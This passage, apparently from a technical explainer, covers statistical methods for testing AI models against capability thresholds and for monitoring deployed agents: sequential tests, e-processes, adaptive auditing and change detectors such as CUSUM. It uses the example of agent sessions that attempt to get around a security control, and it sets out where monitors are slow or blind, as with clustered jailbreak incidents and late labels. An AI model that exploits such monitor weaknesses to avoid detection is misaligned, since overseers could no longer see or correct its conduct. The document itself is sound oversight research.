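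This is acceptable only if the developer doesn't mind whether a model in that range passes or fails. Suppose its published policy put the threshold at 10%, but it chose 15% as the test's upper rate because a wider gap requires fewer trials. Nearly four in ten models exactly at the published threshold would pass. The upper rate should be the lowest rate that the developer is unwilling to miss. Testing 5% against 10% takes about 128 trials on average when the true rate is 10% and 159 when it is 5%, compared with about 290 for a fixed-size test.

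Tests of intermediate models also take longer. When testing 5% against 15%, Novikov and colleagues found that an SPRT averages 72 trials if the true rate is about 8.2%. That is still fewer than the fixed-size test's 93, but one run in a hundred needs 269 or more. With error rates of 0.1%, the SPRT averages 388 trials for an intermediate model, compared with 322 for the fixed-size test, and one run in a hundred takes about 1,500. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient ways to evaluate language models, notes that sequential methods may also need almost the full benchmark to compare two models that perform similarly.

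In 1957, Kiefer and Weiss proposed looking for the test with the shortest average length at whichever true rate makes that average longest. In Novikov and colleagues' solution for the example, the average at 8.2% falls from 72 trials to 65, the slowest 1% of runs take at least 134 trials instead of 269, and no run exceeds 182. *Fading Boundaries* (2020) explains that the test's two boundaries draw together until they meet, which limits its length. The average is longer at 5% and 15%, where the SPRT is optimal. A developer with a release date and a budget for expert graders may value a known maximum more than a low average.

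A simpler remedy is to stop an ordinary SPRT at, say, 150 trials and accept that the test will not reach a decision on some models. Whether the safeguards apply to those models depends on where the developer has placed the burden of proof.

If the true rate lies outside the range between the two hypotheses, the test is faster and makes fewer errors. For example, a model that succeeds 22% of the time will fire the trigger in about 99.7% of tests. Clearing a model after 27 straight failures rules out a success rate of 15%, but it doesn't show that the rate is 5% or less, even though textbooks describe the lower boundary as the point at which one "accepts" the null hypothesis. The ordinary 95% upper bound after 27 straight failures is 10.5%. If the policy is meant to catch models that succeed once in a hundred attempts, this test will clear them almost every time.

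### Testing by betting

Wald's guarantee also depends on the evaluator following a plan that sets two rates and two boundaries and requires testing to continue until the results reach a boundary. AI developers often can't follow such a plan because money runs out, a release date moves, or a worrying result leads to another round of tests. Newer methods cover these cases. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) reviews them and explains them as a form of gambling.

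Someone who doubts the null hypothesis that the model's success rate is 5% can bet against it. They start with $1 and stake all their money on each trial. The bet pays $3 per dollar if the model succeeds and about 89 cents if it fails. If the true rate is 5%, the average payout per dollar is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = $1, so the bettor can't expect to profit. If the true rate is 15%, the average payout is $1.21, and the money tends to grow. Large winnings are therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

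The payouts of 3 and 0.895 are the same factors as in Wald's test, so the bettor's money always equals the likelihood ratio. Ramdas and colleagues note that this is the best bet for someone who thinks the rate is 15%, because it makes the expected logarithm of their money grow fastest. The bet also works for the more realistic null hypothesis that the rate is *at most* 5%, because at rates below 5% the average payout is less than $1 and the bettor expects to lose.

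The bettor's fortune is an example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is never negative. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of an e-process is at most 1 whenever the tester stops. The decision to stop may depend on everything seen so far, but not on future results.

Ville showed in 1939 that, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that such a fortune *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the bettor plans to stop on reaching $20. Their expected fortune under this plan cannot exceed $1, but a chance of more than 5% of reaching $20 would put it above $1. So a trigger that fires when the e-process reaches 20 has a false-alarm probability of at most 5%, and one that fires at 100 has a false-alarm probability of at most 1%. These limits hold however many times anyone looks, and methods with this property are called anytime-valid.

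*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that the resulting test is Wald's test without the lower boundary. It can fire the trigger but never clear a model. A second bettor can supply the lower boundary by betting against the hypothesis that the rate is at least 15%. Their bet returns a third of the stake after a success and about 1.12 times the stake after a failure, so they reach $20 after 27 straight failures. Running both bets gives almost exactly the original SPRT, with boundaries of 20 and 1/20 instead of 19 and 1/19.

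In practice, the evaluator can pause testing and resume it later if neither fortune has reached $20. Suppose the budget runs out after 60 trials with the first bettor holding $8. The evaluator can report this figure as it stands. If more funding arrives in June, testing can resume from $8, and the trigger fires if the fortune reaches $20, two and a half times as much. The evaluator can resume for any reason, even because $8 looked worrying. This addresses the problem that the frequency of Google's early-warning evaluations may depend on earlier results.

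*Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) shows that an evaluator who has to stop for good at $8 could hold a lottery with an 8-in-20 chance of firing the trigger and still stay within the 5% limit. The mathematics is valid, but few regulators would accept a safeguard that depended on a lottery.

### Choosing the bet

Anytime-valid tests guarantee few false alarms, but not that the trigger will fire when it should, which depends on how well the bettor chose the bet. With the 15% bet and a true rate of 15%, the trigger fires after roughly ln 20/0.070 ≈ 43 trials, plus a few for overshoot. *Near-Optimal Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences with Possibly Dependent Observations* (2022) gives the general formula, log(1/α) divided by the average log evidence per trial, and notes that no test with the same limit on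 false alarms is faster on average.

Now suppose the bettor expected a rate of 60%. Their bet pays 12 times the stake after a success and 42% of it after a failure. If the true rate is 15%, the fortune shrinks by about 30% per trial over the long run. The trigger will never fire, even though the model is over the threshold, unless the model succeeds several times early on. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) lists careless betting among the main pitfalls of these methods and recommends simulating a test's power before using it.

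The bettor can hedge by splitting the first dollar among several bets. If half of it goes on a rate of 15%, the total fortune is always at least half of what betting the whole dollar on 15% would have produced. If the true rate is 15%, making up that difference takes only about ten more trials. The bettor can also adjust the bet as results come in, as long as each bet is placed before the next trial. Choosing a bet after seeing the outcome invalidates the guarantee, so an auditor would want timestamps on both the bets and the outcomes.

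Betting can also be used to estimate the true rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval, like an ordinary significance test, allows for only one planned look at the data. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after every trial, with a 95% probability that *all* of them contain the true rate. To construct one, the evaluator runs a separate betting test against every possible rate at once. The interval after each trial contains the rates whose bettors have not yet reached $20.

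Suppose a model succeeds in 10 of 100 trials. The ordinary exact interval runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. A confidence sequence that gives equal weight to all rates runs from 2.9% to 22.8%. It is wider because it remains valid even if the developer checks the results after every trial. A developer can base the whole trigger on such a sequence, firing it when the lower end rises above 5% and clearing the model when the upper end falls below 15%. Readers then see the range of plausible rates as well as the verdict.

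Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *CELEUS* (2026) combines e-processes with active testing, in which the evaluator chooses the test items expected to be most informative. The resulting intervals remain valid as testing proceeds.

Some rules for stopping early don't carry this kind of guarantee. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a tool from Britain's AI Security Institute that stops sampling once a Bayesian interval for the score is narrow enough. In nine validation runs of about 2,000 planned trials each, it would have eliminated between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tool is useful for measuring a score with fewer trials, but a precise estimate doesn't necessarily show which side of a threshold the score lies on.

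Precision rules are also weakest near zero, where results for dangerous capabilities often lie, because a run of failures quickly produces a narrow interval. In a simplified version with one success rate and a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible beforehand, just 81 straight failures make a 97% interval less than five percentage points wide. A model with a 1% success rate has a 44% chance of producing them. To guard against this, Pilditch's tool multiplies the interval's width by five when measured performance is below 1%. In the simplified version, that raises the requirement to 416 straight failures, which the same model has a 1.5% chance of producing. The nine validation runs never triggered this safeguard because the lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately.

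The paper adds that evaluators should present the items in random order for every method in this section. If they run the easy items first, early results will overstate the model's ability, and a sequential test may fire the trigger before reaching the hard ones.

### A few scheduled looks

Many developers review results at only a few meetings, so they have little use for a method that lets them check the results after every trial. Clinical researchers designed group-sequential tests for this situation. The evaluator collects results in batches and, at each planned look, compares all the data so far with a stricter boundary than a single test would use.

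The main designs differ in how they divide the permitted false alarms among the looks. Pocock's 1977 design uses the same boundary at every look. For five equally spaced looks and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the trigger fires when the result is at least 2.41 standard errors from the null value. A boundary of 1.96 would give a false-alarm rate of 14%. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 design lowers the boundary from 4.56 standard errors at the first look to 2.04 at the last.

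Pocock's design therefore stops sooner when the effect is large. O'Brien and Fleming's has more power for the same maximum number of trials, because it reserves most of its permitted false alarms for the final look. In simulations of drug trials, *Online control of the False Discovery Rate in group-sequential platform trials* (2021) found that O'Brien and Fleming's design always had more power, but Pocock's always reduced the number of patients needed by more, in some scenarios by more than twice as much.

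A safety trigger could use both boundaries, because it can err in two directions. A developer that wants to detect a crossing quickly would use Pocock's boundary for firing the trigger. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary suits clearing a model, because it is almost impossible to pass on the first small batch of results, when the evidence is thin and commercial pressure may be strong.

Both designs originally assumed a fixed number of evenly spaced looks. Lan and DeMets relaxed this in 1983 with a spending function, which specifies how much of the permitted false-alarm rate the evaluator may use by each stage of data collection. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) gives functions that approximate the two earlier designs. If the total permitted rate is 5%, the function approximating Pocock's design allows the evaluator to use 3.1 percentage points by the time half the data are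 in, and the one approximating O'Brien and Fleming's allows 0.6.

The number and timing of reviews need not be fixed beforehand. If a review slips from March to April, the evaluator works out how much data has arrived and calculates the boundary from the function. Moving a review because a grader was ill is harmless, but adding one because the last result was close can push the false-alarm rate above its limit.

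In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied a Pocock design to results for 206 vision-language models on 31 benchmarks. Stopping when the confidence interval reached ±2.5 points cut the evaluation cost by 80%. Another of their stopping rules, for threshold crossing, ends the test once there is enough confidence that a model is above or below a set score.

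Their method assumes independent observations, a number of looks fixed in advance and batches large enough for the normal approximation. The approximation is reasonable for their first batch of 600 examples but poor for 20 expert-graded attempts at a task with a 5% success rate. In the second case, an evaluator should calculate the boundaries from exact binomial probabilities.

Sokolova and Sokolov measured how much the extra freedom of an e-process reduces its power to detect an effect. They simulated a trial comparing two groups of patients, with 20 evenly spaced looks at the data. A group-sequential design in the style of O'Brien and Fleming detected a real effect 86.1% of the time, and an e-process 72.3% of the time. Under continuous monitoring, the e-process had more power.

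The gap varies with the design. In simulations for a different statistical problem, *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) found that e-value tests came very close to Pocock's method when effects were large and tended to outperform O'Brien and Fleming's. But it notes that designs with a fixed maximum sample tend to have more power than open-ended ones.

Sokolova and Sokolov also tested a Bayesian rule that stops when the probability of a real effect passes 97.5%. With 20 looks, it raised false alarms about 13.5% of the time. Lowering that rate to 2.5% required a threshold of about 99.8%, which reduced the rule's power to 68.8%. A developer that plans to fire a trigger when its staff are "97.5% sure" would face the same problem if the staff reconsidered after every batch.

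The choice of method depends mostly on who controls the schedule. If a developer can commit to four reviews of a fixed set of tasks, a group-sequential design will usually detect more for the same money. An e-process is better when results are reviewed at irregular times, when several teams contribute results, or when testing may resume after it seemed finished. Wald's test, or the Kiefer–Weiss version with its fixed maximum, suits an evaluator who runs expensive trials one by one and can specify one acceptable and one unacceptable rate in advance.

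The frameworks now in force mostly let developers retest whenever they see a reason to. This favours the e-process for outsiders who have to rely on the result, even though it has less statistical power.

### Auditors who choose the next test

So far the evaluator has drawn trials from a fixed population of tasks. Red-teamers instead try something, see where the model looks weak and test further there. The average score over such trials means little, because the tester was looking for bad cases. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, ask what anyone can conclude from this kind of search.

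Their May 2026 paper concerns systems that ought to perform well. It defines a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a minimum share of use (5% in the experiments) and on which the system's average score is below a required level. It then sets up two null hypotheses. The *model's null* is that no failure mode exists, so rejecting it means the auditor has demonstrated one. The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's search method will find a failure mode within a set number of observations and stay on failing inputs from then on. If this null is rejected, the system has passed this audit.

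Before each observation, the auditor picks a group of inputs and bets that the system will perform below the required level on it. Under the null hypothesis that no failure mode exists, the system meets that level on every group the auditor is allowed to pick, so no method of picking can be expected to make money. The auditor may use intuition, an algorithm or another AI model, and may change methods partway through. If the auditor raises an alarm only when the fortune reaches $20, the chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%.

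The auditor's null is harder to test, because a search that has found nothing might succeed on the next attempt. Zhou and colleagues prove that, until the auditor's budget of observations is used up, no anytime-valid test of this hypothesis can have more power than its false-alarm rate, so it would do no better than rejecting at random. Their procedure therefore starts betting against the auditor's null only when the budget has run out. It continues until one of the two fortunes passes $20 or the data end. The two hypotheses cannot both be true, so using two tests keeps the overall chance of a false rejection at or below 5%.

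In their first experiment, the system answered the 448 science questions of the GPQA benchmark. The researchers simulated its accuracy so that they could plant failures of known size. The required accuracy was 85%. Accuracy in chemistry was 25% to 40% in the version with a large failure, 60% to 77% in the version with a small failure, and 92% to 96% in the version with no failure. The auditor could use up to 40 observations before testing of its own null hypothesis began, with a maximum of 250. The researchers repeated each setting 100 times.

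They compared several auditors. One knew where the planted failure was and could reject the model's null after only 15 to 25 observations. The adaptive auditor didn't know, so it retrained a small set of neural networks after each answer to predict where the system would fail. It had the most power when it also adjusted the size of its bets and used an idea from change detection to allow for a period of learning before it found the failure. Auditors that fixed their sampling in advance did much worse. They often missed the planted failures and passed the flawed system.

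A second experiment used real errors from a language-model pipeline that had extracted information such as housing problems and drug use from 81 clinical notes. The notes were coded in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons with human annotators. Overall agreement was 88%, above the required 83%, but 11 categories fell below 83% and the worst reached 58%. Over 40 repetitions, the same adaptive method again had the highest power of the methods without inside knowledge. It learned to sample the less accurate categories more often, and the correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84.

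To use the method for a dangerous capability, an evaluator would reverse the scores and search for a group of tasks on which the model succeeds too often. The evidence from finding such a group doesn't depend on the auditor's skill, but the evidence from a pass does. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two null hypotheses become exact opposites, so that passing certifies the whole system, only if the auditor is "asymptotically consistent". An auditor is consistent in this sense if, whenever a failure mode exists, its choices eventually settle on failing inputs, given unlimited observations.

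The paper lists search algorithms that have this property, but an audit with a budget of 40 observations and a maximum of 250 is far from unlimited. The proof also covers only failure modes above the minimum share of inputs. With that minimum set at 5%, a system could fail on every request of a rarer type and still count as sound. An auditor who writes new test questions instead of sampling real ones may be unable to tell what share of actual use those questions represent.

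Zhou and colleagues warn against claiming overall robustness when the auditor is weak, and they leave measuring auditor quality to future work. A positive control would provide that measurement, as the planted failures did in their first experiment, as long as the auditor has the same budget as for the real model.

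## Monitoring a continuing stream for a change

When an evaluator tests a fixed model, all the results share one success rate, and the evaluator wants to know which of two candidate rates it is. After release, the rate may change partway through the results, for example after the first thousand, and nobody knows in advance when or whether it will.

Suppose a developer's reviewers check a random sample of an AI agent's sessions for incidents, such as attempts to get around a security control. Normally 5% of the sampled sessions contain an incident, and the developer wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 15%. The example of Wald's test used the same two rates, so each incident again multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3, and each clean session multiplies it by about 0.895.

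Wald's test makes a poor monitor because it would usually clear the system after about 50 cases and then stop. Removing its lower boundary, which leaves an e-process, lets the test continue, but cases from before a change can then delay its detection. While the rate is 5%, the logarithm of the ratio falls by about 0.051 per case, so after 1,000 cases it stands near −51. If the rate then rises to 15%, the logarithm climbs by 0.070 per case and needs about 720 cases to return to zero. The first 1,000 cases are evidence that the rate used to be 5%, but they don't show whether it has since changed.

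### Detectors that start afresh

CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this problem by never letting the sum of evidence fall below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln Lₙ), starting from W₀ = 0

Lₙ is the likelihood ratio for the nth case alone. In the example, an incident adds 1.10 to the sum and a clean case subtracts 0.11. The detector raises an alarm when the sum reaches a set level. If that level is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, seven incidents in a row will raise the sum from zero to the alarm level. After a thousand clean cases the sum is still at or near zero, so it can rise as soon as incidents become more common. The last time the sum was at zero before the alarm is a rough estimate of the change point.

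The main alternative is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which Shiryaev proposed in 1961 for a continuous-time process and Roberts in 1966 for separate observations, according to *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009). Its statistic is

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × Lₙ, starting from R₀ = 0

The change point is unknown, so any case so far could be where the change began, and each possible starting point has its own likelihood ratio. CUSUM uses the largest of these ratios, while Shiryaev–Roberts uses their sum. After an incident, a clean case and another incident, the largest ratio is 8.1 and the sum is 13.7.

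### Run length and worst-case delay

A monitor that runs indefinitely needs a different measure of false alarms from a test that ends. This is usually the average run length, the average number of cases before a false alarm when nothing has changed. If reviewers check 50 cases a day, an average run length of 1,000 cases means a false alarm about every 20 days. Individual run lengths vary widely. For CUSUM they roughly follow an exponential distribution, so the first false alarm has a nearly 10% chance of coming within 100 cases and about a 63% chance of coming within 1,000.

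A monitor cannot both limit the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm, as the anytime-valid tests in the previous section do, and guarantee prompt detection whenever the change occurs. Tajer (2026), in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, proves that if a detector's expected delay has a fixed upper limit, its chance of a false alarm in each block of observations cannot fall below some positive minimum. Over enough blocks, a false alarm becomes certain. The detectors in *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but their delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

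Delay also needs a definition, because it depends on the data before the change. If CUSUM is halfway to its alarm level when the rate rises, it will raise an alarm sooner than if it is at zero. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a detector by its expected delay for the worst possible change point and the worst possible history before it. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the sum at zero, so its worst-case delay is the average time it takes to raise an alarm from a fresh start.

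Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal by this standard, meaning that as the required run length grows, the ratio of its delay to the shortest possible delay approaches one. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal at every run length. No other detector with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay if the observations are independent and both rates are known.

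Moshe Pollak's 1985 criterion is less pessimistic. It still assumes the worst change point, but averages the detection delay over the histories that have not yet caused an alarm. According to the survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), CUSUM is asymptotically optimal by this criterion too. The exact optimum for a given run length remained unknown in general until Tajer's September 2026 paper. Tajer found that classical detectors can be improved on, though only slightly in the example with normally distributed data, where the best Shiryaev–Roberts variant was at most about 2% slower than the new rule at a run length of 10.

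Shiryaev–Roberts has its own exact optimality property. *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009) explains that the procedure minimises the average detection delay when the change comes in the distant future, after a long series of false alarms. A developer is in a similar position if it investigates each alarm, finds nothing, restarts the monitor and keeps monitoring for years.

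All of these results assume that the change lasts. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) warns that the usual criteria may not suit short-lived changes, where a late alarm is of little use. If a new jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) works for two days before the developer blocks it, the monitor should be judged by its probability of raising an alarm within those two days, which can be low even if the average delay is short.

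### What fewer false alarms cost

The trade-off between run length and delay follows from two steps. The first uses the betting interpretation of likelihood ratios to connect the alarm level to the run length. Suppose a bettor puts a new dollar on "the rate has risen" at every case and also bets all earlier winnings again. The bettor's total is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. If the rate is still 5%, the bets are fair, so the expected total when the bettor stops equals the expected number of dollars put in, which is the expected number of cases. A monitor that raises an alarm when the total reaches $1,000 therefore runs for at least 1,000 cases on average. CUSUM counts only the winnings from the most successful of these dollars, so its run length at the same alarm level is at least as long.

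The second step is to find how fast the evidence accumulates after the change. The average gain per case is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data from one distribution can be told apart from data from another. If the incident rate rises from p₀ to p₁, the divergence is

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

For a rise from 5% to 15%, D is 0.070, the same average gain that determined the length of Wald's test. The logarithm of the statistic has to reach the logarithm of the alarm level, so

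delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

At a run length of 1,000, the formula gives a delay of 6.91/0.0703, or about 98 cases. At 10,000 it gives 131. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 33 cases, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the run length.

| Rise in incident rate | D per case | Delay at run length 1,000 | Delay at run length 10,000 | Delay at run length 100,000 | Cost of each tenfold increase |
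|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 0.070 | 98 | 131 | 164 | 33 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.021 | 334 | 446 | 557 | 111 |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 0.0013 | formula fails | 7,097 | 8,871 | 1,774 |

A rise to 10% is half as large as a rise to 15%, but takes more than three times as long to detect. For small changes, D is roughly proportional to the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the delay.

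A change in the rate of the rare event is even harder to detect, although that rate also triples. Most cases carry almost no information because only one in a thousand contains an incident. At a run length of 1,000, the formula gives a delay of more than 5,000 cases, which makes no sense because a monitor that ignored the data and raised an alarm every 1,000 cases would detect the change sooner. A useful monitor for rare events needs a much longer run length and many more cases. Reviewing 8,871 cases takes about six weeks at 200 a day and less than five days at 2,000 a day. For rare and serious incidents, a developer will usually gain more from screening more sessions at lower cost than from a better detector.

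The formula is a first approximation, and it overestimates the delay at these run lengths. In the main example, a CUSUM with an alarm level of ln 1,000 has a true average run length of more than 25,000 cases and a worst-case delay of about 90. If the developer lowers the level until the true average run length is 1,000, the likelihood ratio needed for an alarm falls to just under 40 and the worst-case delay to about 44 cases. At a run length of 10,000, the delay is about 75 cases. The tenfold increase in run length therefore adds about 31 cases to the delay, close to the formula's 33, so the formula predicts differences in delay between run lengths more accurately than the delay itself.

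Setting the lower level requires accurate knowledge of how the data behave before the change. Without this knowledge, Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version, because it can safely use the simple level and always raises an alarm at least as soon as CUSUM with the same level. In the example, the true run length of the Shiryaev–Roberts version at a level of 1,000 must lie between 1,000 and about 3,000, since a single incident can at most triple the total. Shin and colleagues also give an upper limit on the average delay, which adds a term for the variance of the evidence and is 137 cases in this example.

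### When nobody knows the new rate

The example assumed that the new rate would be 15%. A CUSUM designed for that rate climbs on average only if the true rate is above 9.2%. If incidents rise from 5% to 8%, the sum still tends to fall, and an alarm depends on a chance cluster of incidents. At a run length of 10,000, the alarm takes roughly 600 cases, compared with about 400 for a CUSUM designed for 8%, and the gap widens as the alarm level rises. A rise larger than the design assumed is little concern, because at a rate of 30% the sum climbs 3.6 times as fast as it would at 15%. A developer that uses a single detector should therefore design it for the smallest rise it would want to act on.

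With the generalised likelihood ratio, the evaluator doesn't have to choose a rate in advance. For each possible change point, the evaluator finds the rate that best fits the data since then and uses it to calculate the evidence. Shin and colleagues note that this often works well in practice, but that its memory and computing time keep growing with the stream. Using only a window of recent data stops this growth, but the best window length depends on the size of the change, which is unknown. The evaluator also chooses each bet after seeing the outcome, so an alarm level of 1,000 no longer ensures a run length of 1,000.

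A mixture, the hedged bet from the previous section, keeps the guarantee. If the bettor splits each new dollar equally among rates of 7%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 50%, and the true rate is 15%, hedging adds at most about 23 cases to the delay by the formula. The survey *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the number of components a mixture needs depends on the alarm level and on the gap between the rates before and after the change.

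Shin and colleagues' e-detectors extend this argument to data for which nobody can write down a likelihood ratio. An e-detector is any non-negative running statistic that meets one condition: if nothing has changed, its expected value when the monitor stops is at most the expected number of observations so far, whatever the stopping rule. Raising an alarm when the statistic reaches 1,000 therefore ensures an average run length of at least 1,000, as it did for the bettor who adds a dollar per case. To build an e-detector, the evaluator starts a new e-process at every observation, then takes either their sum, as in Shiryaev–Roberts, or their maximum, as in CUSUM. An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so mixtures have the same guarantee.

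The developer doesn't have to assume that the incident rate was constant before the change. The rate can drift, and cases can depend on one another, as long as each new case has at most a 5% chance of containing an incident given everything that came before.

Shin and colleagues demonstrate the method on eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They count a team as poor if its expected points margin is −1 or worse, look for an improvement to more than +1, and assume only that no margin exceeds 80 points. With a run length of 1,000 games, or about 12 regular seasons, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, LeBron James's first after returning to the team. Points margins vary from season to season in ways that would be hard to model, as do incident rates when a product's users and features keep changing.

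### Monitoring a risk limit

Often the developer has a limit in mind rather than a particular new rate. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, designed a monitor for a system whose expected error should stay at or below a limit, such as 10%. Errors are scored from 0 to 1. After each decision, the monitor multiplies its fortune by

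1 + λ × (error − limit)

where λ is the size of the bet. The monitor sets λ using only past errors. It bets nothing while their average is at or below the limit, and bets more as the average rises above it, especially if the errors vary little. This limits how much of the fortune it loses during quiet periods. The data may shift in any way, gradually or suddenly, and observations may depend on one another.

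The fortune is an e-process, so if the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches 1/δ, the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm is at most δ. Unlike an e-detector, the fortune does not restart. In a simplified setting with a fixed bet size, Timans and colleagues show that the worst-case delay grows in proportion to how late the violation begins, because the fortune must first recover from its earlier losses. They suggest calculating the bet size from a sliding window of recent errors so that the monitor reacts sooner.

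They compared it with a simpler method that raises an alarm whenever the average observed error exceeds the limit. In one experiment, an image classifier had to flag pictures from outside its usual dataset, and the share of such pictures rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. They tracked many cut-offs for flagging a picture, with an error limit of 10%, a permitted false-alarm probability of 10% and 50 repetitions.

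With a window of 50 observations, the simple average raised alarms after a mean delay of 77 steps, compared with 349 for the betting monitor. But the simple average exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate at 71% of the cut-off settings, while the betting monitor raised no false alarms at any of them. The 77-step mean also makes the simple average look faster than it was, because alarms raised before the violation count as negative delays. When almost all the pictures changed at once early in the stream, neither method raised a false alarm, and the betting monitor was slightly faster, at 90 steps compared with 104.

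The results were similar on two datasets with natural shifts. In the first, a classifier of land use in satellite images became less accurate over the years. With a one-year window, the betting monitor took 239 steps to detect the decline, and the simple average took 137. On data from a decaying naval gas turbine, with a window of 50, the betting monitor took 394 steps and the simple average took 146. The simple average again exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate at some settings on both datasets.

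The betting monitor raised no false alarms in any of the reported settings, although its design allowed them in up to 10% of runs. It is therefore more conservative than these data require, and some of its extra delay comes from protecting against worse cases than those tested. A developer that can accept occasional false alarms would do better with an e-detector. The betting monitor's guarantee covers each cut-off setting separately, so a developer that keeps switching to whichever setting still looks safe needs a further correction.

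### Monitoring text and images

Both CUSUM and the risk monitor need a score for every case, such as "incident" or "no incident", so a developer that watches for one kind of incident can miss a change of another kind. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a monitor that learns what to look for as the data arrive. The paper shares several authors with the adaptive auditing work in the previous section and uses a similar idea.

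Before each new observation, the monitor uses past data to estimate when a change might have happened, and trains a classifier to distinguish observations before that point from those after it. It then bets that the classifier will give the next observation a high score. The payoff is that score minus the classifier's average score on a calibration set, a small sample collected before monitoring began. If nothing has changed, new observations should score about the same as the calibration set, so the monitor cannot reliably profit, even with a very flexible classifier. The monitor combines the bets in a Shiryaev–Roberts total.

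The calibration set only approximates the data before the change, so the guarantee is approximate too. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length reaches its target in the limit as the calibration set grows. In simulations, 30 calibration observations were enough. Run lengths fell short only with the smallest set (10 observations) and the longest target (10,000).

The researchers tried several ways of representing the data. One used embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents a text or image. Another had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, propose yes-or-no questions about what might have changed and answer them for each observation. An ensemble averaged the two detectors. For comparison, they also ran monitors that checked for change in a direction fixed in advance.

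In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The question-based monitor detected the change fastest, and was only slightly slower than an ideal monitor that knew the true difference between the two sets of reviews. Its questions came to include whether the review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. A fixed monitor aimed at ambiance with a written description was slow, so knowing what will change is apparently not enough if the description translates poorly into embeddings. In a stream of bird photographs, where the share of birds with yellow bills or white crowns rose, the ensemble was fastest and the question-based monitor was second.

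The third test used clinical notes that an AI system had drafted for rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, together with the doctors' edits. The vendor updated the model in February 2026 without saying exactly what had changed. All the adaptive monitors detected the update substantially faster than the fixed ones. This time embeddings did better than questions, probably because the update changed the notes as a whole, but the questions helped explain the alarm by showing that doctors were removing unnecessary material less often than before.

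The alarm had detected an improvement, and a later section discusses how to separate harmless shifts from harmful ones. The test was also easier than live monitoring would be. Zhou and colleagues drew notes at random from the 60 days on either side of the update, which gave them independent observations and an abrupt change. Live monitoring must also account for changes in the language model that answers the questions. If the provider replaces that model without notice, the answers may shift even though the notes have not, and the run-length guarantee no longer holds.

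### Late labels and clustered incidents

Timans and colleagues assume that the correct label arrives immediately after each decision, but reviewing a possible security incident may take weeks. At 50 cases a day, a two-week review adds 700 cases to the delay, far more than the 33 that a tenfold increase in run length adds. Zhou and colleagues' monitor can avoid this wait because it checks for changes in the data themselves, but for the same reason the developer can't use it to determine whether incidents have become more common.

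Late labels don't affect the false-alarm guarantee if the developer enters results in the order it sampled the cases. Entering them as they arrive is riskier, because the time a review takes often depends on its outcome. If reviewers close clean cases in a day but spend three weeks confirming an incident, a growing stream of cases will look safer than it is. If users report incidents at once but the developer waits a month before marking a case nobody has reported as clean, the first results will be mostly incidents and the monitor will raise a false alarm.

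Dependence between cases can be a bigger problem. E-detectors allow it only if the chance of an incident stays at or below 5% after every possible history, and an average rate of 5% does not ensure this. Suppose incidents come in runs of five, because a user who finds a working jailbreak tries it five times, but the average rate is still 5%. Each run multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3⁵, or 243. Two runs separated by no more than 36 clean cases will raise a CUSUM above an alarm level of ln 1,000. This causes a false alarm about every 400 cases on average, compared with more than 25,000 if the incidents were independent.

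The simplest remedy is to sample users rather than sessions, and count each user once however many incidents they cause. The monitor then has fewer observations and a lower baseline rate, so real changes take longer to detect. It can also miss an increase in incidents per user if the number of users causing them stays the same. Detecting that increase would require a second monitor.

The delay formula relies on stronger assumptions than the run-length guarantee. Shin and colleagues' limits on delay require the data after the change to be independent of the data before it, and the simple version also requires the new observations to be independent of one another. If a new jailbreak spreads through a few groups of users, incidents may arrive in bursts with long gaps between them, and a monitor with a calculated average delay of 98 cases could take several times as long.

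## Setting the alarm level from the costs of error and delay

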